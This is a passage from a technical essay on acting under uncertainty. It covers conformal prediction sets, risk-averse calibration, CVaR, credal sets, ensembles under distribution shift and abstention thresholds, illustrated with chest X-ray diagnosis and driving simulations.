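The argument holds for a model of any quality, but a poor model needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and a very poor one may list nearly every condition for every patient. The argument also requires exchangeability, which holds if the hospital draws the calibration cases and the new patient at random from the same population. Exchangeability fails under distribution shift, for example if the calibration films come from Stanford and the new patient is at another hospital. Some conformal methods address this by reweighting the calibration cases, which requires knowledge of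 the shift, or by adjusting the cutoff as errors are found, which requires prompt feedback about recent cases.

### The best worst case

Acting on a prediction set requires a decision rule, because coverage alone doesn't determine an action. The usual choice is the max-min rule, which ranks actions by their lowest utility among the conditions in the set and selects the highest-ranked one.

| Action | If normal | If COVID-19 | Worst case in the set |
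|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Further testing | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The rule orders the test, with a guaranteed utility of 4. Simeone gives a short proof of the guarantee:

1. Let v be the lowest utility of the chosen action within the set.
2. Whenever the true condition is in the set, the action yields at least v.
3. The true condition is in the set with probability at least 95%.
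4. The action therefore yields at least v with probability at least 95%.

For this patient the guarantee is weaker than what actually holds, since testing yields at least 4 under every condition. With this utility table, the max-min rule selects testing for every set that contains more than one condition. It selects another action only if the set is {normal}, {pneumonia} or {COVID-19}. This helps explain some of the experimental results below.

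Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only the sets and their coverage, and the miss rate is below 50%, no rule has a better guarantee than worst-case choice. Whatever action the agent picks, the true condition might always be the member of the set for which that action does worst. The agent can't rule this out, because it is compatible with 95% coverage.

### Which set to use

Many different sets have 95% coverage, and some are more useful than others. Take a patient with probabilities of 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.41 for lung opacity, 0.05 for normal and 0.04 for COVID-19. The cutoff of 0.955 excludes COVID-19, and under the max-min rule the choice is a test with a guaranteed utility of 4, the value of testing a healthy person. Excluding "normal" instead leaves a set with exactly 95% coverage and raises the test's guaranteed utility to 7. The second set is better for this decision,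 although the first keeps the more probable conditions.

Kiyani and colleagues consider policies that choose an action for each patient and a certificate, which is a utility that the action should reach. The action must reach its certificate for at least 95% of patients, and the best policy has the highest average certificate. This is VaR, except that the 95% applies across all patients rather than to each patient separately. Their main theorem is that some collection of prediction sets with 95% coverage, combined with the max-min rule, achieves the same average certificate as the best policy.

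The proof builds the sets from the policy. For each patient, collect the conditions under which the policy's action would reach its certificate. The true condition is in this set exactly when the certificate holds, so the sets have at least 95% coverage. Within the set, the policy's action never falls below the certificate. The max-min action has the best worst case in the set, so it can't fall below the certificate either. (If no condition reaches the certificate, the set is empty, and the proof adds one condition under which some action earns the highest utility in the table.)

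For the example patient at a 12% miss rate, doing nothing has the highest VaR, at 10. Only "normal" gives that utility, so the prediction set is {normal}. Its probability is 90%, which meets the required 88%. The max-min rule applied to this set chooses to do nothing.

A VaR agent can use the right prediction set the way a risk-neutral agent uses calibrated probabilities. The set contains much less information than the probabilities, since it doesn't show which of its members is more likely. However, whoever designs the set still needs the probabilities, so the theorem moves the difficulty to the design step.

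The theorem also assumes that the action doesn't change the condition. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, but not for predicting whether a patient will recover, which depends on the treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach to such problems by building a separate set of possible outcomes for each action.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm called Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC). It builds the prediction sets from the model's probabilities and uses held-out data to correct for the model's errors.

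The first step is to compute, for each patient x and coverage level t, the highest utility θ(x, t) that some action reaches with probability at least t. For the example patient, doing nothing yields 10 with probability 90%, so θ is 10 for any coverage up to 90%. Above 90%, the best option is the test, and θ falls to 4.

Next, RAC divides the coverage among the patients. Only the average has to be 95%, so it can give less coverage to patients for whom it would be expensive and more to those for whom it is cheap. A single number β sets the value of coverage, and each patient gets the coverage t that maximizes

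θ(x, t) + βt

For the example patient there are two serious options. Doing nothing with 90% coverage is worth 10 + 0.9β, and testing with full coverage is worth 4 + β, so testing is better once β exceeds 60. More generally, RAC sends home a patient who is probably healthy if the probability of illness is below 6/β. At β = 60 this threshold is 10%, compared with about 44% for the risk-neutral rule.

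The last step fits β to the calibration cases. With 99 of them and a 5% miss rate, RAC assumes in turn that each of the four conditions is the new patient's true condition, which makes 100 labeled cases. For each assumed condition, it finds the smallest β for which the sets contain the labeled condition in at least 95 of the 100 cases. It keeps the assumed condition if the new patient's set contains it at that β. The conditions it keeps form the final set, and the max-min rule picks the action.

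One of the four trials uses the patient's actual condition, and in that trial the algorithm treats the new patient exactly like the other 99. Because the patients are exchangeable, the final set contains the true condition with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though poor probabilities lower the guaranteed utilities.

### Experiments on X-rays and films

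Kiyani and colleagues trained an image network on 70% of the chest X-ray collection, calibrated on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%, using the utility table above. They compared RAC with the risk-neutral rule applied to recalibrated probabilities, and with the max-min rule applied to ordinary conformal sets. They built the ordinary sets with three scores, one designed for the max-min rule.

RAC had higher guaranteed utilities than the ordinary sets at every miss rate tested, and a higher average utility. At a 2% miss rate, it took no action in fewer than 10% of COVID-19 cases, compared with over 60% for the risk-neutral rule. Its average utility was less than 5% below that rule's.

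The second experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film earns its rating minus 3, and not recommending it earns 0. The max-min rule therefore prefers to recommend a film only if every rating in the set is 4 or 5. At a 5% miss rate, RAC made 75% fewer critical errors (recommending a film the user rated 1 or 2), but its average utility was 15% lower than the risk-neutral rule's.

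Neither experiment compares RAC with a risk-neutral rule that has a larger penalty for serious errors. For patients who are probably healthy, RAC in effect applies a stricter threshold on the probability of illness. A risk-neutral agent would also test the example patient, at the same 10% threshold, if a missed illness had a utility below about −46 instead of 0 or 1. The results show that a hospital with this model could miss far fewer cases of COVID-19 while losing little average utility, but not whether it needs prediction sets to do so.

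### A guarantee on average

The 95% guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hold even when the prediction sets miss the true condition of every sick patient. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are like the example patient and the other half are certain to be healthy. If every patient gets the set {normal}, coverage is 90% in the first group and 100% in the second, which averages 95%. RAC can therefore send everyone home with a guaranteed utility of 10, including the 10% of the first group who are sick.

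Conformal sets guarantee 95% coverage on average across patients, but Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe them as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for each individual patient from a finite sample. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the sets' actual coverage typically varies by about 2 percentage points around 95%, and with 9,999 cases by about 0.2.

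The simplest way to strengthen an overall 95% guarantee is to require 95% coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as age bands. Kiyani and colleagues note that most of their theory extends to this requirement. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action. At least 95% of patients sent home must reach their certificates, and the same must hold among those tested, quarantined or given antibiotics. Without this requirement, low failure rates for some actions can offset a high rate for another. If a hospital sends home 30 patients out of 100 and tests the other 70, five failures among those sent home and none among those tested satisfy a 5% limit overall, even though 17% of the decisions to send someone home failed.

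For this stronger guarantee, Zhu and colleagues prove only one direction of the theorem, that sets with 95% coverage for each action yield a policy with a 95% guarantee for each action. The converse can fail, so the best policy of this kind may not correspond to any collection of sets. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because the max-min rule may give some patients a different action from the original policy. These patients' guaranteed utility doesn't fall, but they move from one action's group to another's, and coverage within a group may then drop below 95%.

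The paper's example has a default action that is moderately good for everyone and a specialized one that is excellent in a few easy cases and poor elsewhere. The best policy can reserve the specialized action for the easy cases. A set-based method has to guarantee coverage within whatever group its sets create, and it may have to use the default for borderline cases.

The algorithm replaces the single β with one parameter for each action and fits them together on the calibration data. Zhu and colleagues tested it on the same X-rays and utility table, and reported how often each method chose each action at a 5% miss rate:

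| Action | Risk-neutral | RAC | Guarantee for each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 44.45% | 30.94% | 4.87% |
| Antibiotics | 1.82% | 0.68% | 1.11% |
| Quarantine | 0% | 0% | 2.72% |
| Further testing | 53.73% | 68.38% | 91.31% |

The rate of critical errors fell from 3.99% with RAC to 0.35%. Much of this drop probably comes from testing nearly everybody. A hospital that tested every patient would make no critical errors, because testing isn't the worst action for any condition, but it would lose 6 points for each healthy patient it tested instead of sending home.

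Zhu and colleagues reply that their method isn't much more conservative than RAC, since its sets contain 3.37 conditions on average, compared with 3.25 for RAC. Both averages are high, given that there are only four possible conditions. RAC's average is also hard to reconcile with its decisions. RAC chose something other than testing for 31.6% of patients, and with this table the max-min rule does that only when the set contains a single condition. Even if every other set contained all four conditions, RAC's average would be only 3.05. The 31.6% and 3.25 figures may come from different random splits of the data.

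Coverage for individual actions improved but stayed below the target in one test. For one rare action, the new method covered 92.7% of cases, compared with 87.1% for RAC. When the team made the action even rarer in the calibration data, the new method's coverage stayed at about 93%. In the film experiment, the method met the target for both actions, and its average utility stayed within 5% of RAC's.

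A guarantee for each action is still an average over everyone who receives that action. In the clinic where RAC sends everybody home, this is the same as the average over all patients. Protecting the sick patients there would require coverage for each condition, for example prediction sets that include COVID-19 for 95% of the patients who have it. Kiyani and colleagues mention this kind of guarantee as a subject for future work.

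### Losses outside the set

Like VaR, the max-min rule ignores how bad the rare outcomes are, in this case those in which the true condition is outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the sets but change the goal to the average loss, assuming the least favorable probabilities that are compatible with the coverage. For a given action, let L_in be the largest loss within the set and L_out the largest loss outside it. The worst possible average loss is then

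L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0)

At most a fraction α of the probability can lie outside the set. If the largest loss outside the set exceeds the largest loss inside it, the worst case puts the full α on that outside loss. Otherwise, the worst case lies inside the set and the formula reduces to the max-min rule.

Suppose the example patient has the set {normal} at a 12% miss rate, and let the loss be 10 minus the utility. Doing nothing has a loss of 0 inside the set and up to 10 outside it, so its worst-case average loss is 0.12 × 10 = 1.2. Testing has a worst-case average of 6, so the patient goes home under both rules. If leaving pneumonia or COVID-19 untreated has a loss of 100 instead, the worst-case average for doing nothing rises to 12, and the patient gets the test under the new rule but still goes home under the max-min rule.

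Wang and Dobriban also designed prediction sets to suit their rule and repeated the X-ray experiment with both loss tables. With the original table, their method made fewer critical mistakes than RAC, but its average loss was slightly higher. When they multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by ten, RAC's average loss rose sharply at higher miss rates, while their method kept its average loss low and made almost no critical mistakes. In a simplified driving task based on road images, RAC's average loss began to rise once the miss rate passed about 3%.

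When the loss table in the X-ray experiment assigned large losses to severe errors, the risk-neutral rule, which minimizes average loss, did well on average again, and the new method's average loss was nearly the same. The new method's advantage is that it limits the average loss without relying on the model's probabilities when it chooses an action from a set.

Another fix is to optimize CVaR. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, show that the best CVaR policy also corresponds to a prediction set, which contains the states in which the loss stays below the policy's VaR. The max-min rule minimizes the largest loss inside its set, whereas the CVaR policy minimizes the average excess loss outside its set. The CVaR policy therefore needs the probabilities of the states outside the set, which the set alone doesn't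 provide.

The VaR and CVaR policies were both tested on aiming a radio beam at a phone whose position was uncertain. In the simpler simulation, the estimated direction was off by 3 degrees to one side or the other, and the level α was 30%. Once the probability of one side reached 70%, the VaR policy abruptly aimed all the way to that side, because the other side now fell within the 30% that VaR ignores. The CVaR policy moved the beam gradually as that probability rose.

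In a more realistic simulation of central Munich, Farzaneh and Simeone set a limit of 0.25 on the CVaR of the loss over the worst 20% of cases. RAC exceeded the limit in 53.4% of 500 trials, and the CVaR method never did. RAC's guarantee doesn't cover CVaR, so a hospital or network operator can't rely on it to control the size of rare losses. The CVaR method achieves its guarantee by adding a margin for sampling error to the CVaR estimated from calibration data.

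### The utility table has to come from somewhere

RAC needs a table of utilities to construct its sets. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that people will struggle to write one down in some settings. They suggest estimating the utilities or developing methods that need only a person's preferences between actions. They leave both to later work, along with the question of how much an error in the table matters.

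Once the prediction set is fixed, the max-min rule uses only the order of the utilities. If a doctor replaced the numbers in the table with any others that ranked the 16 combinations of action and condition the same way, the rule would choose the same action. This makes it less demanding than maximizing average utility, which depends on the sizes of the differences. The drawback, which Wang and Dobriban exploit, is that an error that is already the worst outcome can become a hundred times worse without changing the decision.

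RAC as a whole depends on the sizes of the utilities, because it compares them across patients when it divides the coverage. If testing a healthy person had a utility of 3 instead of 4, RAC would send home patients with an illness probability below 7/β rather than 6/β, and the recalibrated β would also change. Two hospitals with different utility tables could therefore get different sets from the same model and the same X-rays. Ordinary conformal sets avoid this because they are built without utilities, but they led to worse decisions in the experiments.

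### Do people need coverage?

Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that coverage may not be what a human decision maker needs. A risk-neutral doctor who has no information beyond the model's can act as if a calibrated probability were true. The same doctor has no comparable way to use a prediction set, because it doesn't show which of its members are more likely. The max-min rule gives a precise way to choose an action based on the set, but only for someone who wants the best worst-case outcome.

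The paper describes several ways people might use a set instead. Someone might treat every member as equally likely. For the example patient, this raises the assumed chance of COVID-19 from 5% to 50%, which gives quarantine and testing the same expected utility, 6 points. Someone else might give the conditions in the set a total probability of 95%, divided in proportion to how common each one usually is. If conditions A, B and C normally have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and the set is {B, C}, this person arrives at about 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. This misreads how conformal sets arise, because among patients who receive that particular set, the true condition may lie outside it much more or less often than 5% of the time.

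Other people decide first and then check whether their answer is in the set, or use the set to narrow down what to look for. Narrowing the search could save a busy doctor time when there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, a benefit that the coverage guarantee doesn't measure. Hullman and colleagues suggest that designers might do better to fix a minimum utility or a maximum set size and then maximize coverage, the reverse of what RAC does.

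Hullman and colleagues accept that risk aversion may be a reasonable assumption in medical diagnosis and treatment, where the max-min rule tells the doctor what to do. A hospital using RAC can also display the recommended action and its guaranteed utility instead of the prediction set, so nobody has to interpret the set.

Neither reply helps a doctor use information that the model doesn't have. Suppose the example patient mentions that their partner has just tested positive for COVID-19, which is ten times as likely if the patient has COVID-19 as if they don't. A doctor who has seen the model's 5% probability of COVID-19 can raise it to about 34%, but one who has seen only {normal, COVID-19} or the advice to order a test has no probability to update.

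## Acting when the probabilities themselves are uncertain

Risk aversion can't protect an agent from a hazard whose estimated probability is zero. CVaR multiplies the probabilities of bad outcomes by at most 1/α, so a probability of zero stays zero. Raising the penalty doesn't help either, because even a million-point penalty for a crash adds nothing to the expected loss if the crash's estimated probability is zero.

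Scarce data can easily produce such an estimate. Löhr and colleagues simulated a car with two routes to its goal. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives crash (1 − 0.9³). The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. The car loses 1 point per step and 8 points for a crash, which ends the drive, and gains 40 for reaching the goal. The short route averages 20.4 points, while the detour always earns 14.

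An agent that knew these figures and maximized CVaR over the worst 10% of drives would take the detour, because the worst 10% on the short route are all crashes. In the simulation, however, the agent must estimate the crash rates from recorded visits. With three visits to each hazardous cell on the short route, there is a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that the record contains no crash. If it contains none, the short route seems to earn 32 points every time, and even an agent that looks only at the worst case takes it.

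### Ambiguity aversion

John Maynard Keynes described a puzzle about unknown probabilities in 1921, and Daniel Ellsberg popularized it in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. A player names a color, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins $100 if the color matches. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever color they have to name.

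No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify preferring the first urn for bets on both red and black. Those preferences imply that red and black each have a probability below 50% in the second urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

Ambiguity aversion is this preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Risk aversion can't explain it, because both bets pay either $100 or nothing. A risk-averse person who considered red and black equally likely in the second urn would value the two bets equally. A risk-neutral person can also be ambiguity-averse. If they think the share of red balls could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, they might pay up to $50 for a bet on the first urn but only $30 for a bet on the second.

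### The worst plausible average

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the evidence, such as all those that put the probability of drawing a red ball between 30% and 70%. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for an agent that has such a set. The agent computes each action's expected utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. Their axioms weaken the independence condition, so that a preference between two options only has to stay the same when both are mixed with the same guaranteed outcome.

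Engineers call this kind of problem distributionally robust optimization. They usually build the set from all distributions within some distance of the observed frequencies. Simeone uses total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With k possible conditions and n observed cases, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ if its radius is

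r = √((k log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose a hospital has seen 10 patients with identical findings, of whom 9 were healthy and 1 had COVID-19. With the four conditions of the X-ray table and δ = 5%, the radius is 0.54. Doing nothing has an average utility of 9.0 at the observed frequencies. In the worst plausible case, 54 percentage points of probability move from "normal" to an illness with a utility of 0, and the average falls to 3.6. Testing always has a utility of at least 4, so the agent orders the test. If the hospital has seen 100 such patients, 90 healthy and 10 with COVID-19, the radius is 0.17 and the worst average for doing nothing is 7.3, so the agent sends the patient home. An agent that used only the observed frequencies would make the same decision in both cases.

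With 95% probability, the chosen action's true average utility is at least as high as the worst-case figure. Simeone points out that, for a fixed action and many cases, the true average falls below an estimate taken directly from the frequencies about half the time.

CVaR is also a worst-case average, but only over reweightings of the estimated probabilities. None of the ten patients had pneumonia, so its probability is zero under every reweighting, whereas the total variation set allows up to 54%.

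Under the worst-case rule, tossing a coin can improve the guarantee. A player who lets a fair coin choose the color has exactly a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains. Simeone notes that robust policies may have to randomize for this reason. Randomizing means treating identical cases differently, which few hospitals would accept.

### Counting the evidence nearby

The radius formula requires many patients with identical findings, but no two X-rays are identical. Löhr and colleagues count similar cases instead:

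1. A trained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from just before its final layer.
2. Each training case gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close its embedding is to that of the new case.
3. The total weight is the evidence, e. Each class's share of the total is its estimated probability.
4. The credal set contains every distribution that explains the weighted cases at least α times as well as the estimate does.

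Here α is a plausibility level, separate from the tail level of CVaR. The set consists of the distributions p that satisfy

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e

where p̂ is the estimate and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The radius grows as the evidence thins.

Take α = 0.95, for which log(1/α) is 0.051, and a patient whose neighbors in the training data are all healthy:

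| Evidence | Radius | Estimated probability of illness | Highest plausible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 0% | 64% |

The method then chooses the action with the smallest CVaR, the average loss above a cutoff, under the least favorable distribution in the set. It fits the cutoff on held-out data. If α is 1, the set contains only the estimated distribution and the rule is ordinary CVaR. If the tail level is 100%, the rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's. A user can therefore use α to set how cautious to be about the probabilities, and the tail level to set how cautious to be about large losses.

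### Driving, triage and corrupted images

In the driving task, each cell's credal set is a range of crash probabilities, with α = 0.15. For a hazardous cell with no recorded crashes, the range extends up to 85% after one visit, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. Löhr and colleagues ran 150 simulations for each amount of data. The CVaR agent using point estimates took the hazardous route when data were scarce, but the one using credal sets never crashed.

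Without risk aversion, an agent with the same credal sets would have taken the short route instead. After twenty crash-free visits to each cell, that route's worst plausible average is about 21 points, which is higher than the detour's 14. For a risk-neutral agent this is the right choice, since the short route's true average of 20.4 is also higher.

On a larger map, a belt of 329 hazardous cells lay across the short route, each with a 1.2% crash probability. The point-estimate CVaR agent still took the short route with 67 recorded visits per cell, and reliably avoided it only with 167 or more. Choosing the option with the best estimate favors options whose estimates are too good by luck, which is probably what happened here. A hazardous cell had a 45% chance of showing no crash in 67 visits, so the agent could find a path through cells with no recorded crashes.

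Löhr and colleagues compared the credal agent only with agents that used point estimates, and a Bayesian agent might have done just as well. If it starts by treating all crash probabilities as equally likely, after twenty crash-free visits it gives the next visit a crash probability of 1/22. The chance of a crash over three cells is then 13%, so the worst 10% of drives would all be crashes, and a Bayesian agent that maximized CVaR would take the detour too. The experiment shows that point estimates are dangerous when data are scarce, but credal sets may not be the only remedy.

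The triage simulation also included a case where the training data contained no septic patients from the unusual subgroup. In that case, a network trained to minimize CVaR failed in the same way as the risk-neutral one, and the credal method's CVaR was 6.9, compared with 6.4 when the data included 120 such patients.

For images, the team corrupted photographs of blood cells at five levels of severity. As accuracy fell, their method's credal sets widened substantially, while those of earlier, mostly ensemble-based methods barely widened. On pathology images, their method's CVaR of the logarithmic score was at least as good as that of two networks trained on CVaR, at every tail level and severity. Its average penalty was slightly higher than theirs when the images were lightly corrupted and lower when they were heavily corrupted.

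The image results are weaker evidence about decisions, because a forecaster can keep the CVaR of this score low with vague forecasts. Giving each of the nine tissue types a probability of 1/9 results in a penalty of 2.2 on every image, however corrupted. When the team lowered α toward zero, the forecasts approached this uniform one, and their CVaR was good but their average penalty was much worse.

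### Ensembles and Bayesian averaging under shift

A more common approach is to average the predictions of several models and act on the result. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared nine such methods, which approximate Bayesian averaging, in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained two types of network to recognize sleep stages in recordings from mice, and tested them on similar mice and on five groups that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, where lower is better.

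| Network | Similar mice | Five shifted groups |
|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, single | 9.4 | 24.2 |
| U-Sleep, ensemble of ten | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| CNN-GRU, single | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| CNN-GRU, ensemble of ten | 7.3 | 18.7 |

Ensembles helped most under shift, but their scores there were still more than twice as bad as on mice similar to those in the training data. A Bayesian approximation that needs less compute, applied only to the last layer, made almost no difference. Some of the shifted groups were small, with as few as four day-long recordings.

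Experiments on ordinary photographs show the same pattern. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 on clean images to 0.206 on the most corrupted ones, though the ensemble was still the best calibrated of the four methods tested.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that produce embeddings, on satellite images with simulated clouds. Average accuracy fell from 84% to 15% under the heaviest cloud, and almost every model became overconfident. None of three common remedies restored calibration:

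- Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the ECE of encoders pretrained on satellite images at 0.40 under moderate cloud.
- Ensembles helped somewhat under moderate cloud, but made one encoder's calibration worse under the heaviest.
- A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that replaced the final layer, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images.

Choosing the encoder that was best calibrated on clear images helped little, because calibration on clear images had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with calibration under moderate cloud.

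Counting nearby cases may be unreliable when images are corrupted. Lehmann and colleagues also found that corruption changed the embeddings from encoders pretrained on satellite images less than those from other encoders, although accuracy fell about as much. If a corrupted image keeps nearly the same embedding, it stays close to the training cases, so the evidence remains high and the credal set stays narrow around a wrong estimate. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the embeddings and that this dependence needs more study.

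### When the set is too wide

A credal set can be so wide that every action looks bad. In the driving task, the detour avoids this only because each of its cells has 1,000 crash-free visits on record. Its highest plausible crash probability is 0.19% per cell, or 4.6% over the whole route. With 100 visits per cell, the route's probability would be 38%, and the cautious agent would take the hazardous route instead. The detour's length also counts against it, because a car that crashes late on a long route has accumulated more step penalties than one that crashes on a short route.

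Raising α narrows the set, but the right value isn't obvious. Löhr and colleagues used 0.95 for triage and 0.15 for driving. If they had used 0.95 for driving, the highest plausible crash probability after eight crash-free visits would have been 0.6% instead of 21%, and the agent would have taken the short route.

### Missing guarantees

Simeone's radius has a finite-sample guarantee, but Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can have one. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) call a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution. Suppose a valid set puts the probability of label A between 0.6 and 0.7, of B between 0.3 and 0.4, and of C between 0 and 0.1. The prediction set {A, B} then has at least 90% coverage for that case, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average across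 cases.

Javanmardi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume validity in practice, so they calibrate on cases whose full label distribution is known, for example because many people labeled each image. Coverage then reaches the target with high probability. For numerical predictions, *CREDO* (2026) computes an interval from a credal set and applies a conformal correction that guarantees coverage on average. Like other conformal guarantees, both guarantees can fail under distribution shift, when the probabilities are least certain.

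### Unfamiliar cases and wrong answers

Researchers often judge credal sets by whether the sets widen on unfamiliar inputs. Löhr and colleagues tested networks trained on blood cell images with breast ultrasound images. A random ultrasound image had higher uncertainty than a random blood cell image 98% of the time with their own method, but only 4% of the time with one ensemble method.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty is about which label to assign, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A network trained on trucks and cars may confidently label a dog as a truck. More training data can even make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, because it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters while those inputs remain just as unfamiliar.

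Löhr and colleagues reply that their method compares each new case directly with the training data. But Li and colleagues found that methods based on distances between embeddings can also fail. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based score rated a dog as less familiar than an image from the trained classes only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, because the embeddings of cats and dogs overlapped.

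Even if a hospital could detect shifted inputs perfectly, it wouldn't know whether a diagnosis is wrong, because a network may correctly read a film from a new scanner and misread an ambiguous film from the old one. In the sleep study by Sørensen and colleagues, replacing a single U-Sleep network with an ensemble improved the detection of shifted recordings from 72% to 81% on the same kind of measure, but improved the detection of passages on which two human scorers disagreed only from 76% to 77%.

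Training for detection can also make predictions worse. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

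## Abstention: when a model should decline to answer

In the examples so far, the agent has had to pick one of the listed actions, even when they all looked bad. A model can also abstain, giving no answer on the case. Simeone treats abstention as one more action with its own utility, which can be a fixed number or the utility of whatever action somebody else then takes.

Suppose that when the X-ray model abstains, a radiologist reads the film within the hour, and that this is worth 6 points whatever the patient's condition. If the relative probabilities of the three illnesses stay the same as before, a risk-neutral agent sends the patient home when the total probability of illness is below 40%, abstains between 40% and 53%, and tests above 53%. It still sends the example patient home, because that patient's probability of illness is only 10%.

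### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the simplest version in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and in 1970 analyzed how errors fall as the machine rejects more characters. A right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the model should abstain when

1 − p > c

A model should abstain when the probability of error exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. This rule gives the lowest average loss of any rule based on the same probabilities, because it picks the option with the lower expected loss in each case.

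With an abstention cost of c = 0.2, the model answers only if it is at least 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which uses the same cost as its example, points out that this rule doesn't need the exact probability. The model should answer whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Overconfidence therefore does harm here only when it moves a case across the threshold, for example when the model estimates 85% but the true probability is 70%. If there are only two possible answers, one of them always has a probability of at least 50%, so a model with c above 0.5 never abstains.

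### Penalties for wrong answers

Tests often express the same trade-off in points. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and no answer earns 0. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 9 it is 90%. A model with 70% confidence should answer when λ = 1, which gains 0.4 points on average, and abstain when λ = 9, because answering would lose 2 points on average. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 / (1 + λ).

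RadLE 2.0, a benchmark of 200 radiology cases, uses symmetric scoring. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right one earns, and "I don't know" scores zero. The benchmark's developers found that several of the 16 models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Under this scoring, dropping a group of answers helps only if the wrong ones outweigh the right ones, so these models were answering many cases that they were more likely to get wrong than right.

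### How risk aversion changes the threshold

A risk-averse agent needs more confidence than a risk-neutral one before it answers, provided that abstaining has a guaranteed result. An agent that maximizes value at risk (VaR) at the 5% level answers only if it is at least 95% sure. The penalty for a wrong answer does not change this threshold, because VaR does not depend on the size of rare losses.

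Suppose an agent maximizes CVaR at level α, and its probability of error, e, is smaller than α. The worst fraction α of outcomes then consists of all the errors, which score −λ, and some right answers, which score 1. Their average score is 1 − (1 + λ)e/α. If abstaining scores 0, the agent answers only if e is below α / (1 + λ).

| Agent | Confidence needed, λ = 1 | Confidence needed, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
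| Risk-neutral | 50% | 90% |
| Maximizes VaR at 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Maximizes CVaR at 5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

A high threshold alone doesn't prove risk aversion, since a risk-neutral agent facing a penalty of 39 has a threshold of 97.5%. Testing at several penalties gives more evidence.

### Abstaining, deferring, asking, flagging and refusing

Papers on abstention often put several different responses under one name. Imagine that a doctor on a night shift uploads a chest film, and that the model's best guess is pneumonia, at 55%. The model could respond in several ways:

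- It abstains by returning no diagnosis. The doctor decides what happens next.
- It defers by sending the film to the radiologist on call, whose diagnosis then counts.
- It asks for more information, such as the patient's temperature or last year's film, and then tries again.
- It flags the film as unfamiliar because the patient is six years old and all the training films came from adults. The flag would be just as appropriate if the model had put pneumonia at 99%.
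- It refuses if the doctor wants a report that hides the pneumonia from an insurer. The model may be certain of the diagnosis, but the request is harmful.

A model that declines to interpret a scan can defer to a radiologist, which is no use if the radiologist is away until morning, or ask for last year's film, which is no use if there isn't one. An evaluation that counts both responses only as "abstained" can't show whether the model chose a useful one.

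*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical language models, used a single label for questions on which a clinician would defer, request more information or order further tests. Annotators applied it to 38 of 49 altered questions. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 others that a clinician could have answered. It clearly abstained too rarely, but because the label covers all three responses, the figures don't show how many of the 33 missed cases needed a blood test and how many needed a specialist.

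### Why the cause of the uncertainty matters

Chow's rule uses only the probability of error, so it treats all causes of uncertainty alike. But what to do instead of answering depends on the cause.

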